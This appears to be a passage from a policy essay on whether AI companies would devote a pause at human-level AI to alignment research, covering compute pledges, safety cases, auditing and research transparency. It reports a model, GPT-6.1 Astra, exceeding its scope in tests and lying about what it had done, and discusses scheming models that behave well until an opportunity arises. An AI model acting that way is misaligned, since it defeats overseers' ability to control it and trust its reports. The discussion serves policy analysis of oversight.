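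Governments would be tempted to use the AIs for military work. Two countries that held AI at human level could each have millions of expert AIs able to design weapons or break into networks. Each government would have a reason to leave alignment research to the other, because it could copy the other's alignment methods, while a new weapon helps only the country that owns it. Inspectors might confirm that nobody was training a stronger model, but a government would be very unlikely to let foreigners read the records of its military work.

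Some of these activities would also help alignment, since new chips can run more AI researchers and better security protects the models from theft. But alignment might get only what the other uses left over.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-documented promise of resources for alignment in July 2023, when it pledged its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, less than a year later. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to that amount. Executives routinely refused the team's requests for chips beyond its quarterly budget. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only around 1–2% of the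 company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, but their account agrees with what Jan Leike, the team's former co-leader, wrote publicly when he resigned. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Several sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire Sam Altman and then lost his influence. One source said the trouble had started earlier. Either way, the team's access to chips seems to have depended on how much influence its leaders had.

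The pledge was also vague. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%, and listed several possible meanings. The table shows what share of OpenAI's total computing power the team would have received each year under three of them, if that total had doubled annually (an invented rate).

| Meaning of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
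| 20% of the July 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of that amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| 2% of that amount for three years, then 14% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.75% |

The pledge referred to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so the team's share of the company's total would have shrunk as OpenAI grew, even if it had kept its word. On the last interpretation, the 1–2% that the New Yorker reported would have been roughly on schedule for the first year, with most of the chips due in the fourth, but OpenAI disbanded the team before then.

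After Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman described a different approach to safety. According to Kahn, they put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe. A pause at human level would need the research they played down, because the pause is meant to prepare for much smarter models.

### What companies spend on safety now

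Good current figures for how much effort AI companies put into safety are hard to find. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, including informing the public and advocating regulation, but he didn't say how large the fraction was. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says without measuring it that AI companies assign a small percentage of their human researchers to alignment. A reply to the essay uses 5%, but only as an example.

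Even a precise figure for a company's safety effort would mean little without a definition of safety. Its safety staff might include people who study whether models scheme, build filters against misuse, or protect servers from hackers. All of this work is useful, but only the first group is directly studying how to align a smarter AI.

The 2026 pauses give better evidence because they show what companies did when they slowed down. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Most of the first group came from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期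 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Anthropic gives up a lot by moving these people, since they know how it trains its models and rivals would love to hire them. They may also help alignment research more than extra chips would, because a shortage of people who can judge the AIs' work is likely to limit how fast the research goes. But neither report gives the number who went to alignment. An engineer who patches internal software makes it harder to steal from Anthropic but learns nothing about whether its next model will be honest. Anthropic is also reviewing its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data, which does concern alignment directly because they shape how a model behaves.

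Anthropic's 14-day waiting period resembles the proposal on a small scale. During those 14 days, the newest model can't help improve later ones, but it can do security and safety research once Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use.

OpenAI spent its pauses mostly on containment and monitoring. The company writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. That is a sensible way to resume training safely, but it doesn't solve alignment, which is what a pause at human level is supposed to do.

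### Whether human-level AI would change companies' priorities

Many plans for building superintelligence safely include using human-level AI to speed up alignment research, a step that *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* calls "alignment bootstrapping". According to the essay, the plans of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several individual researchers include this step.

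The essay argues that companies probably would not slow down at human level to put their AIs on alignment research. Their staff are already human-level intelligences, and most of them work on making AI more capable. If it made sense to put most human-level AIs on alignment, it should also make sense to put most human researchers on it now. The essay therefore predicts that companies will divide their AIs between the two kinds of work as they divide their staff. The leading company will also be at most a few months ahead of the second, so it will have the same excuse for racing as it does today.

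A company could answer that current AIs are far from dangerous, and that it will change its priorities when they become nearly dangerous. According to the essay, an ideally altruistic company might push capabilities first and switch at the critical time, but there is little reason to expect this of real companies. It argues that a company with such a plan should prove it by putting safety first now.

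A company might be more willing to assign AIs than staff to alignment research. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, but a company could start ten thousand copies of a human-level AI in an afternoon. The copies would need chips, which in a race the company could use to train its next model. During a pause, those chips would be available, so alignment research would cost the company less. Product development would also cost less, so cheap AI labour would make alignment research more affordable without guaranteeing that companies fund it.

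Replies to the essay also question whether alignment needs a larger share of resources. If a company spends 5% on alignment both before and after AI reaches human level, its alignment researchers will become more capable as the problem gets harder, and might keep up. Alignment research might even speed up more than capability research if a shortage of computing power slows capability research more. But the replies say that more resources would probably keep raising the chance of success, and that pausing capabilities for even a few years at about human level would massively improve the situation.

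Whether 5% is enough depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose that aligning the next generation takes 10,000 researcher-years of work, and that a company can run 100,000 AIs, each of which works as fast as one person. At 5%, it has 5,000 AIs on alignment and needs two years. At 50%, it needs about ten weeks. An international slowdown of ten years could succeed with the smaller share, but a single company with a six-month lead could not. (The numbers are invented, and leave out the time people need to check the work.)

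Incidents also change what companies want. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its requirements, and it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had exceeded its scope in tests and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI still hopes to use the same base model for further training. Altman called the decision a normal part of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users.

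His explanation suggests that commercial pressure helps with faults that customers notice. Customers don't want an agent that lies to them or exceeds its instructions, so a company will work to fix those faults. It would not be under the same pressure to fix a scheming model that served customers perfectly until it had an opportunity to act, and finding out whether a model is scheming is a large part of the pause's purpose.

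Investors don't seem to punish companies for caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. But investors may have been responding to other news in Amodei's essay, which said that Claude had sped up Anthropic's work on replacing outside software. Shares in several software companies fell that day.

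### Reserving a share of the computing power

A company or government could bind itself with a rule that reserves a fixed share of its computing power for alignment research. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, the rule would have to specify a share of the current total, a period too short to put off most of the computing, and chips as good as those other teams use. It would also have to define alignment research.

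The company's own records could show which team used which chips, and outside evaluators could check those records if they had access. Inspecting a data centre from outside wouldn't be enough, because power meters and network taps don't show what an experiment is for.

The easiest way to game the rule is to relabel other work. If OpenAI's estimate is right, monitoring all of a company's models would take a sixth of its computing power, so the company could meet a 15% safety quota without doing any alignment research. Training a model to follow instructions better could count as alignment, but it also makes a better product. A company could also fill its quota with pointless experiments, because AIs can produce as many as it needs.

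Auditors could counter this by examining a sample. If they looked at 200 jobs that a company had labelled as alignment and judged that 60 mainly served its products, about 30% of the claimed spending would be mislabelled, give or take six percentage points. If the company had claimed a 20% share for alignment, the actual share would be about 14%. The auditors would need to understand alignment research well, and the company would dispute the borderline cases.

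Kokotajlo has suggested a legal limit on the share of computing that companies use for research and training. This would avoid having to define alignment, but it would also restrict alignment research. If lawmakers exempted alignment research, companies would have a reason to relabel capability research as alignment, and auditors would again have to tell the two apart.

### Restarting only with a safety case

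A company could promise not to resume training until somebody has accepted its safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. The promise would make safety work the quickest way to get the next model, so researchers who would otherwise have spent the pause on capabilities would have a reason to help with alignment.

OpenAI moved in this direction during its September pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of AI, which makes it hard to match the rigor of the aviation and nuclear industries. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and said its new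 requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI's checks are mostly internal. Several senior managers, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the documentation, and each can veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report. The executives in charge of training are held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and the response to any incident. If nobody acknowledges a serious safety alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may also review the company's decisions, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

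Giving several people a veto is a much stronger safeguard than asking one safety team for advice, and tying executives' reviews to safety gives them a personal reason to care. But all the managers work for a company that loses money while the run waits, and their performance reviews also reward shipping models. A company can also revise a rejected case and submit it again. If reviewers have a 10% chance of wrongly accepting the case for an unsafe run each time it is submitted, the chance that they accept it within ten submissions is about 65%. Reviewers could reduce this risk by keeping a record of every rejected version and asking what had changed in the model rather than in the argument.

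As OpenAI wrote it, the requirement covers only reinforcement learning runs, so a company could continue pretraining and algorithmic research without a safety case. The safety case for a run also needs to show only that the run itself is safe. Strong containment might be enough for that, so a company could pass many such reviews without learning how to align a model that can't be contained. A pause at human level would need a harder test, such as evidence that the company's methods work on models smarter than the ones it used to develop them.

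Outside reviewers would have less reason to approve a weak case. Altman and Brockman have proposed shared thresholds to keep cautious companies from falling behind. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the models. OpenAI doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. The scores it published on its preferred measure of capability come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

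According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It could judge every company's safety cases by the same rules, but it would depend on the companies it was judging. Amodei's proposed law would give the decision to regulators.

Companies may still meet a legal requirement on paper without changing how they make decisions. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but can't see how to write a rule that an unwilling company would find hard to game. Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's AI law, SB 53, that is separate from its own *Responsible Scaling Policy*. He takes this as a sign that even a well-meaning company will give regulators one document and use another for its real decisions.

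### Making the research public

Reserved computing and safety cases both depend on someone getting accurate information from a company. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in Planned Obsolescence that this would be much easier with the "total research transparency" described in *AI 2040*. Anyone could see everything a company's AI researchers can see, including its training code, and run any experiment they can. Model weights and customers' data would stay protected.

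Cotra's argument comes from her own experience. METR's Frontier Risk Report assessed the risk of losing control of AI at several companies. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance by linking it to misalignment. They could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, but not for a detailed description of how a company trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, which the companies could then redact. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the evidence. A friend of Cotra's compared it to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

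If research were public, outsiders wouldn't have to know in advance what to ask. They could see whether a company followed a rule, and could object when it broke the spirit of a vague one. Rivals' researchers would be especially good at this. Outsiders could also judge how much of a company's research was really about alignment. And a company would gain less from saving up algorithms for the restart.

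A company could try to get around the rule by doing its sensitive work in a classified government project, or by describing an experiment misleadingly. It could also hide important results among millions of reports written by AIs. Other companies' AIs could search the reports, but they might miss the same things.

The strongest objection to transparency is that it also spreads dangerous methods. Google published the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. People who think better algorithms are the main danger will worry that total transparency would give the next such discovery to everyone at once, including covert projects with few chips. Transparency works best alongside limits on which research people may do, so that the rules stop dangerous work before it produces anything worth copying.

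Cotra also acknowledges that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. A company that paused on its own would give its methods to rivals that hadn't paused.

Companies could publish only their alignment research. They would give up much less this way, and rivals could use the results. But a long list of papers doesn't show how much of a company's effort went into them, and companies would have an excuse to withhold any alignment method that also made their models more capable.

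Cotra expects the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system of outside auditors, with evaluators working inside the companies. Auditors could see unpublished work without spreading it, and could check both spending and safety cases. But there would be few of them, and they could discuss their findings only with people the company allowed to know.
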